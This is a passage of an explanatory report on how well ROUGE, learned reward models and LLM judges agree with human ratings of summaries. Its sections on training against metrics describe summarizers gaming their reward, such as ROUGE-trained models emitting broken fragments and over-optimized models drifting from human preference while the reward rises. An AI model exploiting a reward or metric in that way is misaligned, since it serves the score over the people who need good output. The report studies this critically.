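Translation metrics have the same problem. Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings on all 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest. When a BLEU gap was statistically significant but smaller than 3 points, raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For gaps of 3 to 5 points, this was still true of about a quarter. Most papers claim gains of 1 or 2 points, and gains of that size matched a real improvement only about half the time. Checking a second metric helps less than one might expect, because the other four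 metrics also made more than half of each metric's wrong decisions.

### How much the close pairs can prove

If the 24 pairs were independent, getting 13 right would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 33% to 74%. That range is too wide to tell whether ROUGE is worthless or mildly useful for systems this close in quality. The data are better evidence that agreement drops for close pairs. A metric that ordered 72.5% of close pairs correctly, which is ROUGE's rate over all pairs, would get 13 or fewer of 24 right only about 4% of the time. That 4% overstates the strength of the evidence, because the pairs are made up of the same 16 systems, and one misjudged system can put several pairs in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues also say that it could be difficult to reach definite conclusions from so few pairs.

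The human scores are also uncertain. When the researchers drew two random sets of 100 articles and ranked the systems by their human scores on each, the two rankings had a tau of only 0.8 to 0.85. The metrics' rankings were almost constant when computed on all 11,490 test articles. Some of ROUGE's apparent mistakes on close pairs may therefore be mistakes in the human ranking.

If noise in the human averages puts the wrong system ahead in a random share e of the pairs, the measured tau is (1 − 2e) times the true one. To shrink a true tau of 0.45 to 0.08, the human order would have to be wrong in 41% of close pairs, not far from the 50% expected by chance. That is possible if the pairs were also nearly tied in the human scores, but Deutsch and colleagues chose them for having similar ROUGE scores. Two systems can have similar ROUGE scores and very different human ratings, for instance if one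 copies and the other paraphrases. Human noise therefore probably explains only part of the drop.

Enough human judgements would show which of two close systems is better, but the number needed is large. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowd workers check summaries by 28 recent systems, on three datasets, against lists of short facts from the references. They then calculated statistical power, the chance that a study will find a significant difference when one exists. Human evaluations of summaries typically cover 50 to 100 articles. With so few, power reached the conventional 80% only if the systems were more than 5 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall. For gaps of 1 to 2 points, it was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500, and most published gains are even smaller. These figures are approximate because the ROUGE gaps only stand in for real differences.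 In translation, Wei and Jia estimate that detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements.

Liu and colleagues collected human scores for 500 articles in each test set and found that automatic metrics correlated relatively strongly with them at the system level, even though all the systems were recent and strong. This suggests that some of the poor results in other studies come from having too little human data. The metrics also benefit from using the same references as the human scores, as they do with REALSumm's checklists.

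Another defence of ROUGE is that quality rises on average over the long run, even though single gains are unreliable. Deutsch and colleagues compare progress in the field to stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small, individually unreliable steps. In their survey, MatchSum (2020) has a ROUGE-1 score of 44.41 and SimCLS (2021) has 46.67. With the 2-point error from the start of this section, the metric would put two systems with a true gap of 2.26 points in the wrong order about 13% of the time, compared with 40% for a typical single gain.

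This defence works only if the errors in successive papers are unrelated and so cancel out. But researchers publish the versions whose scores went up, including those that ROUGE happens to overrate, so the errors tend not to cancel. A rise of half a point in one paper is therefore hardly evidence of better summaries, though a rise of several points over some years is reasonable evidence.

### Close rivals among current models

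The strongest recent test concerns LLM judges that rank chatbots. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges' rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The site had collected more than 1.5 million judgements of over 100 systems. Across a wide range of chatbots, the judges agreed closely with the human ranking, and one setup using Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available model, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with it.

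The researchers then adapted the close-pairs tau, selecting pairs by the gap in human ratings instead of the gap in metric scores. They also left out every pair whose 95% confidence intervals in the Arena ratings overlapped, so the human ranking of the remaining pairs was reliable. Agreement still declined sharply as the gap narrowed, which is the best available answer to the objection that noise in the human ratings causes the drop.

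The result carries over to ROUGE only by analogy, since chat answers are not summaries and the judges are much more capable than word counts. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones have replaced them. A better judge has less bias and can separate closer systems, but the systems being compared change too. Gao and colleagues point out that developers often use these rankings to compare versions of the same model, which differ very little. Summaries by language models can also be close in quality, as they were in the GUMSum ratings.

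## When systems differ in kind or are trained on the metric

System bias, the error that favours one system on every document, can reverse the order of two systems if it is larger than the difference in quality between them. A bigger test set then makes the mistake more certain. Suppose people prefer system A to system B, but system bias puts A 1.5 points behind on average, and the gap varies between documents with a standard deviation of 12 points. B scores higher 55% of the time on a single document, 73% of the time when scores are averaged over 25 documents, 89% over 100, and practically always over 1,000. Averaging over more documents reduces the random variation that sometimes puts A ahead, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

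Bias this large can arise when systems write in different ways and the metric favors one of those ways, or when developers have trained or chosen a system for its score on the metric.

### Extractive and abstractive systems in one ranking

The first problem may explain a result for REALSumm's best systems. When Bhandari and colleagues ranked extractive and abstractive systems together, every metric lost agreement with people, but ROUGE-2 still agreed with them within each kind. Chance may be part of the reason, but a metric that ranks each kind well separately and badly together probably scores one kind too high.

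Six invented systems show how this works:

| System | Kind | Human average | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | extractive | 3.0 | 42 |
| E2 | extractive | 3.2 | 43 |
| E3 | extractive | 3.4 | 44 |
| A1 | abstractive | 3.3 | 38 |
| A2 | abstractive | 3.5 | 39 |
| A3 | abstractive | 3.7 | 40 |

Within each kind, the metric orders every pair of systems as people do, so tau is 1. But an abstractive system scores 5.5 points less than an equally good extractive one would. Among all six systems, the metric orders only 7 of 15 pairs correctly, and tau is −0.07. Among the three that people rate highest (A3, A2 and E3), it orders one of three pairs correctly, and tau is −0.33.

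Across all 25 REALSumm systems, ROUGE still correlated well with the human scores, presumably because strong and weak systems differed more than extractive and abstractive ones did. Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether metrics found the same significant differences between pairs of systems as the human scores did. ROUGE-2 was the most reliable for abstractive systems and ROUGE-1 for extractive ones.

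### GPT-3 against models trained on the references

A clearer case came in 2022, when large language models began to summarize well from a written instruction alone. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO had the best published scores on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence references. Its developers had fine-tuned a separate version on the articles and references of each collection. T0 could follow instructions for many tasks, and its training had included both collections. The third system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that, as far as the researchers knew, had not been trained on either.

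They gathered 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, too recent for any of the systems to have seen. They asked GPT-3 only to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one. Three crowd workers per article read all three summaries and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The workers received no definition of quality and chose based on what they would like to see while browsing the web. The ROUGE-L scores below come from 500 articles in each collection's older test set.

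| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best summary, CNN articles | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Worst summary, CNN articles | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| ROUGE-L, CNN | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| Best summary, BBC articles | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| Worst summary, BBC articles | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| ROUGE-L, XSum (BBC) | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |

GPT-3 has the lowest ROUGE-L score on both collections, 7 points behind BRIO on CNN and 20 behind on XSum. Researchers had treated gaps of 5 points or more as trustworthy, and among older systems large gaps did match human preferences. On XSum, however, people preferred GPT-3 despite a gap four times that size.

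The likely cause is that BRIO and T0 had learned to write like the references. Newsroom, a fourth collection in the study, provides a test because T0 had not trained on it. T0 led GPT-3 by 4 to 15 points of ROUGE-L on the other three collections but trailed it by 0.8 on Newsroom. ROUGE's usual penalty for rewording does not explain the result. GPT-3's ROUGE deficit was largest on XSum's BBC articles, even though it copied more from them than BRIO did. In GPT-3's summaries, 42% of word pairs were absent from the article, compared with 61% in BRIO's.

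People judged summaries of the new articles and ROUGE scored summaries of the old ones, so no single summary has both scores. All three raters agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best on fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3 also wrote more, about 68 words per CNN article against BRIO's 58, and some raters may have liked the extra content. These weaknesses seem too small to undo GPT-3's lead of at least 20 percentage points on both news sources. BRIO lost even with help from the researchers, who replaced about 30% of its BBC summaries by hand because the originals were so poor.

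Goyal and colleagues also tried seven metrics that compare a summary only with the article, without a reference, and none of them reproduced the human ranking on both collections. Some of these metrics had learned from reference summaries as examples of good writing, and others had been tested only on fine-tuned systems.

### Which references can serve as a standard

GPT-3's low scores are due as much to the references as to the counting of words. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked trained raters to score CNN/DailyMail's references and the first three sentences of each article on a scale of 1 to 7. The references averaged 5.54 and the opening sentences 6.23. The opening sentences were 50% longer, but they still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length. The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the raters had preferred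 the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because the journalist assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 it included information not in the article. A system that imitates such references perfectly would be no better than one that copies the start of the article.

By 2023 several studies had found that people liked summaries by language models at least as much as human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite with better references and newer models. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, all among the leading models in spring 2026. The human summaries included editors' synopses of Chinese web novels, official summaries of EU laws in 24 languages, and news reports about scientific papers.

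To qualify, crowd workers had to match experts' ratings on 20 practice items, and 167 of 787 passed. For each of 1,820 documents, three of these workers saw the human summary and five machine summaries, unlabeled and in random order. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six. The human summary ranked above the machine summary in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model and the collection. People rated it 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence than the summaries by GPT and Claude.

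The models might have seen the published references during training, so the researchers paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries, following the same instructions as the models and without AI tools. On the newly summarized documents, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew by 0.03 to 0.09 points in every collection. With 24 new summaries per collection, growth that small could be chance, but there is no sign that the original lead came from leaked references.

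Similarity to a reference measures quality only if the reference is better than the summaries being tested, so people need to rate the references before any metric is used. Where people rate the references above the systems on content, as they did here, comparison with the references can reasonably measure content, but not coherence if the systems already write more coherently. References written for the task, from the same instructions the systems receive, are also safer than headlines or highlights collected from the web, but they are slow to write. The writers in this study had up to two hours for each summary, so 100 documents could take 200 hours.

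Better references alone don't make ROUGE valid, and Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did not test whether it ranks the five models as people do. They did find that the models write alike. Human writers used a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, and reordered the source material more freely than any of the five models. A word-overlap metric would probably penalize the five by similar amounts, which would not affect their ranking. The risk of misranking is greater when one of them is compared with a system fine-tuned on the references, as GPT-3 was with BRIO.

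### How training turns noise into bias

Developers can also create a bias by using the metric as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its output, a typical procedure goes like this:

1. The system writes several different summaries of one article.
2. The metric scores each summary.
3. The training program makes the words of the high-scoring summaries more probable and those of the low-scoring ones less probable.
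4. The cycle repeats with other articles, often many thousands of them.

Step 3 compares summaries of the same article by the same system. The system's average quality and the metric's bias towards it are the same for every summary in the comparison, so they cancel out. This leaves the real difference between the summaries plus the metric's noise, so training depends on summary-level agreement, where ROUGE is weakest. Some of the noise still averages out over many articles. If one reference happens to contain "upheld", another will contain "kept", so training favours neither word overall. But a trick that raises the score on most articles, such as adding a few common words, does not average out. The system learns to use it on every document, and an error that used to vary from summary to summary becomes system bias.

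GRPO, a common recent training method, can amplify metric error. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses it with a reward for topics and length. For each article, the program scores a group of summaries, subtracts the group's average reward from each summary's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the summaries are all about equally good, their small score differences are mostly metric error, and the division makes them as large as real differences in other groups.

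Selecting summaries by their metric score is a simpler form of optimization than training on the metric, so its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose a system writes 100 summaries of each document and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality varies among the summaries with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or 4.12. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 10.3 points. Quality accounts for 1² ÷ (1² + 4²), or 1/17, of that gain. The summaries therefore improve by only 0.6 points on average, and the other 9.7 points are noise.

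An otherwise identical rival might be truly 2 points better before selection but not select its summaries. It would be better by 1.4 points overall, yet score 8.3 points lower on the metric, and evaluating more documents would not close the gap.

Choosing among versions of a system by ROUGE score produces a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions and ROUGE's bias varies among them with a standard deviation of only 0.25 points. The version with the highest score will on average be 0.47 points above the typical one. That is almost as large as the average gap of 0.49 points between the two best systems in the papers Deutsch and colleagues surveyed.

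### Rewarding ROUGE directly

In the bell-curve example, quality still rises a little however hard the system selects, but real optimization can lower it. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained the same network on CNN/DailyMail in three ways. The first version learned to predict each next word of the reference, the standard supervised method. The second started from the first and trained on ROUGE-L alone. For each article, it wrote one summary by always taking its most probable next word and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If the random summary scored higher than the other, its words became more probable, and if it scored lower, they became less probable. The third trained on both objectives together.

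Five crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on ROUGE-L has the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings. It beats the supervised version by 2.9 points on ROUGE-1, about six times the typical published gain, and the scores cover all 11,490 test articles, so luck cannot explain the lead. Checking other kinds of ROUGE would not have revealed the drop in quality, because ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rose too.

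One of its summaries, about the racing driver Jenson Button, trailed off into "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised version's readable summary of the same article scored 41.6. Paulus and colleagues found that short, broken-off sentences near the end were the most common fault.

The reason is probably the formula for F1, which is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. Adding a word increases the denominator by 1 and, if the word matches, the numerator by 2. The word therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. With a ROUGE-L of about 0.39, any word with more than a 20% chance of extending the match raises the expected score, whether or not it makes sense. For ROUGE-2, where scores are near 0.16, the threshold is only 8%. When Paulus and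 colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

### Rewarding a model of human preferences

Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a metric learned from human judgements. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which a rater chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and trained a language model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for output that differed too much from what the original supervised version would write.

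People preferred the resulting summaries. They chose those from a 1.3-billion-parameter model over the reference summaries, written by the posts' own authors, 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of these gains came from the new models writing longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the improvement over supervised training. However, the models that people preferred scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones.

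The researchers also measured how often ROUGE and the larger reward model chose the same summary as a human rater when one model had written both summaries of a post, which is the comparison that training relies on.

| Writer of both summaries | ROUGE | Reward model | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 57% | 70% | 71% |
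| Trained on human preferences, 6.7 billion | 50% | 62% | 60% |

ROUGE did slightly better than guessing (50%) on the supervised models' summaries and no better on the improved ones. Raters also agreed less with one another on the improved summaries, probably because fewer of them had obvious faults, so some of ROUGE's decline reflects a harder task. But in all three rows, the reward model agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with one another. On the improved summaries, even always choosing the longer summary did better than ROUGE, at 56%.

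Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with a reward model as targets for optimization. They had a supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model. Raters then compared the selected summaries with the references. As the number of candidates grew, the preference rate for summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, peaked substantially lower, and then fell faster than the rate for those selected by a reward model.

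A learned metric also stops tracking quality once summarizers are optimized against it heavily enough. In one experiment, researchers trained several summarizers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the supervised model's output. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further gains while raters liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The over-optimized summaries were long, poor and full of oddities, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

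One of the reward model's known errors was a bias toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human raters preferred it 76% of the time. This bias does little harm when a metric only compares finished systems that write at similar lengths. It becomes serious when a system is trained on the metric, because training offers thousands of chances to exploit the error.

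### Gains that people confirmed

Despite these failures, some gains on an optimized metric are real. In Paulus and colleagues' study, the version trained on both objectives beat the supervised one by 1.6 points on ROUGE-1, and people also rated it higher, by 0.28 points for readability and 0.31 for relevance. These differences are small on a 10-point scale and come from 100 articles, but they go in the same direction as the ROUGE scores. The supervised objective penalizes fragments because they are improbable continuations of the text, so the program could raise ROUGE only in ways that kept the writing natural. The penalty used by Stiennon and colleagues has the same effect, and their best models improved in both human preference and reward.

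*LLM-ReSum* is a more recent example that involves no training. A language model writes a summary, and an LLM judge rates its clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5, with a short reason for each rating. The model then revises the summary to fix whatever was rated below a set threshold. People preferred the revised summary in 89% of cases, and the factual accuracy of poor summaries improved by up to 33%.

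Two features of the procedure limit how much revision can exploit the judge's errors. Revision stops once every rating reaches the mark, so there is little to gain from raising a score further. If no version reaches the mark, the program keeps the one whose lowest rating is highest, so a large gain on one quality cannot make up for a loss on another. The summaries also started out poor, which made them easier to improve. The result does not show that hundreds of rounds, or training on the same ratings, would be as safe.

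### Training on automatic scores today

Researchers still train summarizers on automatic scores, though seldom on ROUGE alone. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on several rewards at once and evaluates it mainly with UniEval, an automatic metric for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Balancing several rewards makes it harder to raise one score at the expense of the others. But a gain on UniEval is independent evidence of better summaries only if the training rewards do not share UniEval's errors.

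*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such errors can be hard to see in the scores. The researchers trained a model to condense information about a user from several sources into a short text, and rewarded it for how well the text helped predict the user's actions. They tried three versions of the reward, and the reward on held-out data rose significantly during training with each one. They found that one version had gone wrong only by reading the summaries. When the reward was based on the probability assigned to the correct prediction, the model wrote mostly about the user's past activities, which raised that probability the most, and left out nearly everything from the other sources.

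## Whether language models used as judges do better on single summaries

ROUGE misjudges single summaries largely because it only counts shared words. A language model that reads the article along with the summary can avoid many of those mistakes, so LLM judges usually agree with people about single summaries more closely than ROUGE does. But the gain can be small, and the judges make errors of their own.

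### How a judge scores a summary

The simplest judge is a language model with a prompt that names the task, defines one quality such as consistency, describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and includes the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a request for a single number. Researchers usually send a separate prompt for each quality.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can average the five possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single mark the model writes. G-Eval, a 2023 judge that many later studies copy, works this way. If the model assigns a probability of 10% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 4.2.

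A pairwise judge compares two summaries of the same article and picks the better one. Lawrence and colleagues note that pairwise judges agree well with people but often cannot give a summary a score of its own, which a publisher needs to hold back summaries below a threshold. To get a score from comparisons, their method has the model write five summaries of the article, from the worst possible (1) to the best possible (5), and compare the summary under test with each. A summary that is certainly better than the three worst and certainly worse than the two best scores 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3.

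Either kind of judge could handle the sentences about the court that ROUGE scored wrongly. With the article in the prompt, the model can detect that "lifted" reverses the ruling, and it need not mark down "judges left the prohibition of the medicine in place" for its wording. Most language-model judges also work without a reference, so they don't penalize a summary for including a fact that a reference writer left out.

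### Results for single summaries and for systems

Lawrence and colleagues measured summary-level Spearman correlations on SummEval, averaged over the four qualities. With the small open model Llama-3 8B as judge, plain rating reached 0.34, G-Eval 0.32, a pairwise method 0.36 and their own method 0.37. BERTScore reached 0.23 or 0.35, depending on which language model supplied the embeddings. This small judge was therefore hardly better than a good embedding metric at ranking summaries of the same article. The newer Llama-3.1 8B reached 0.45 with their method.

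Some of a judge's error is random. When Lawrence and colleagues sampled each verdict from the model's probabilities, one sample gave a correlation of 0.09, ten samples 0.21 and a thousand samples 0.36. Using the probabilities directly gave 0.37 without repeated sampling.

*LLM-ReSum* also tested three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters as judges, separately and combined, on the same seven collections as its 14 metrics. It does not state the level of its correlations, but the significance tests give it away. On summaries of Reddit posts, a tau of 0.02 counts as significant, which requires thousands of summaries. On scientific papers, 0.39 does not, which fits the 12 systems in that collection. These are the results for factual accuracy:

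| Collection | What the tau compares | Best judge | Best other metric | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 or 17 systems | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Scientific papers | 12 systems | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Government reports | 12 systems | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Patents | 5 or 6 systems | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reddit posts | all summaries, pooled | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| BBC news | 239 summaries by one system | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
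| CNN/DailyMail | 235 summaries by one system | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Both "best" columns somewhat overstate performance, because each reports the highest score among several candidates, chosen after the results were known. The judge's perfect score on patents means little because it rests on so few systems. The collection has six, but taus such as 0.80 and 0.40 fit five, which form ten pairs. If there were five, the judge ordered all ten pairs correctly, and ROUGE-1, with a tau of 0.80, ordered nine correctly.

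The SummEval result is stronger evidence. The judge, a majority vote of the three models, had a tau of 0.84, which means it put about 8% of system pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25% for ROUGE-2. On single summaries, judges were much better than other metrics at finding the inaccurate ones among one system's BBC summaries, but no better on the Reddit posts.

Judges had most trouble with long documents. For coverage of the government reports, the combined judges reached a system-level tau of at most 0.02, while SummaC, which checks whether the document supports the statements in a summary, reached 0.58. *LLM-ReSum* lists these reports as about 27,000 words long, but that is probably a count of characters, because it also lists SummEval's articles as 2,160 words long. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports the median length of those articles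 as 2,180 characters. If the figure for the government reports is also in characters, the judges failed on reports of roughly 4,500 words, which fit easily into such models' input.

### Which people the judge agrees with

Narayanan compared one judge's marks with both of SummEval's groups of raters, the three experts and the five crowd workers. The judge was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. These are pooled Pearson correlations over all 1,600 summaries:

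| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd workers | One expert and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

On relevance, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The expert agreement in the last column is probably too high a standard for judges, because the experts saw one another's marks before their second round.

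A weak judge can't explain why agreement was higher with the experts than with the crowd workers. Narayanan tried six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd's ratings weren't random either, since one crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

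The system that wrote the summary accounts for about 40% of the variance in the judge's ratings, 27% in the experts' and 1% in the crowd workers'. The crowd workers' figure is what chance would produce, so a metric that ranks systems well would look useless when tested against their ratings. The judge's figure may be higher than the experts' because its ratings contain less noise, or because it favours some systems more than they deserve. Summary length explains little of the difference, because the judge's figure is still 37% after adjusting for length.

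### Which summaries stay hard to judge

A correlation combines all of a judge's mistakes into one number. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people and models have trouble with the same summaries. Seventeen open-weight (downloadable) models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the four qualities, for a total of 6,400 combinations of summary and quality.

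A low mark can come from a poor summary, a strict rater or a quality on which high marks are rare. A many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, separates these causes. For each step on the scale, from mark c to mark c + 1, it assumes:

log of (probability of c + 1 ÷ probability of c) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the severity associated with the aspect of quality being rated, and τ the difficulty of that step on the scale. Suppose θ is 1.2, ρ is 0.3, δ is 0.2 and τ for the step from 3 to 4 is 0. Subtracting the other three from θ gives 0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2, so the rater is about twice as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If the rater were stricter by 0.7, the two marks would be equally likely.

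Cong and colleagues fitted this model separately to the human ratings and to the language models' ratings. The fitted model predicts each rating, and they define residual hardness as the average gap between predicted and actual ratings across a group's raters. If the predictions for three raters are 4.2, 4.0 and 3.6 and their actual ratings are 5, 2 and 4, the gaps are 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4, so the residual hardness is 1.07. A bad summary that every rater rates low is not hard in this sense.

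They then compared the two groups' estimates with Spearman correlations, pooled over the 1,600 summaries for quality and over the 6,400 combinations for hardness:

| Groups compared | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight people, all 17 models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight people, the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| The three experts, the same seven models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

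The larger models agree fairly well with the experts about which summaries are good, but almost not at all about which are hard to rate. Some of this weak agreement must come from the small panels, since three people's marks give only a rough estimate of how hard a summary is to rate. But chance alone would not produce the clear differences between qualities.

Cong and colleagues called a combination hard if its residual hardness was above the group's median. For consistency, which is judged by comparing each statement with the article, 75% of summaries were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Relevance and fluency showed little difference. Features of the text partly predicted which summaries were easy for people but hard for models. For consistency, the most useful features included the number of digits, sentences and negations.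 The prediction was weak, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results come from one collection, one prompt and small models, and residual hardness partly reflects how well the statistical model fits. Still, human review limited to cases that look difficult to a person will miss many of the cases on which such judges are unreliable.

### What the model encodes and the score leaves out

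Low agreement can mean that a judge has no usable information about a summary's quality, or that the information doesn't reach the final mark. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, 2026) tested these explanations with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open models of about 27 billion parameters. They computed marks the way G-Eval does and rounded them to whole numbers.

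While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position before the mark. They used a separate small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert these into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated high or on those rated low. This left 42 to 87 features for each quality, most of them associated with low ratings. They then trained a simple regression, called a probe, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' median rating from these features.

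The table shows agreement with the experts on the other 320 summaries, pooled. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column compares each expert with the median of the other two on all 1,600 summaries.

| Quality | Gemma 3 mark | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 mark | Qwen 3.5 probe | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
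| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The probe did better than the mark in seven of eight cases, although the two gains on relevance are within the margin of error. The negative values for fluency come mostly from the judges' strictness. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma gave the same mark as the experts for only 13% and Qwen for 25%. SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, and the prompt told the judges to mark down formatting problems. The judges ranked the summaries better than they marked them, with a pooled tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen before rounding. This strictness would make a fixed threshold unreliable but does little harm to a ranking.

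Because the probes learned from expert ratings and the judges didn't, Haldar and colleagues also fitted a probe to the judge's own output. That improved agreement, but it still fell short of the probe on the features. A more serious concern is that the same systems and articles appear in both the training and test summaries, so a probe could partly learn to recognize a good system, which would help less on a new one. The experiment also can't show that the model uses these features when it produces a mark. In practice, the method is useful for diagnosis, since it needs a model with open weights and a supply of expert ratings.

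### A judge in place of people in a medical contest

Researchers often check a metric against an LLM judge because they have no human ratings. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes a 2026 contest for systems that turn recordings of doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. The contest ranked systems by Concept F1, which matches the medical terms in a note with those in a reference note. The organizers also had Gemma 4 split each note into single claims and check them against the transcript. Across 21 submissions, the system-level Spearman correlation between Concept F1 and the judge's faithfulness score was 0.91. Olev and Alumäe warn that agreement on single notes may be weaker, and that both scores depend on language models, because a language model also wrote the reference notes.

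The 0.91 correlation also depends on how widely the submissions' scores vary. The baseline had a Concept F1 of 0.245 and the best system 0.563. Olev and Alumäe list both scores for seven submissions, nearly all of them leaders in their track, and the correlation among those seven is 0.71.

Their own system won both tracks after training with Concept F1 as its reward, which could have taught it to list as many medical terms as possible. The judge's scores suggest that this didn't happen. In the track for larger models, 0.08% of the claims in its notes were invented, the lowest share of any submission, and the notes were of average length. But this evidence depends on the judge's accuracy, and no people rated the notes.

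### Objections to relying on judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have adopted LLM judges faster than they have tested them. They question four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable, that they scale, and that they are cheap. They borrow the social sciences' distinction between reliability, which random error reduces, and validity, which systematic error reduces. In this report's terms, random error is noise, and system bias is one kind of systematic error.

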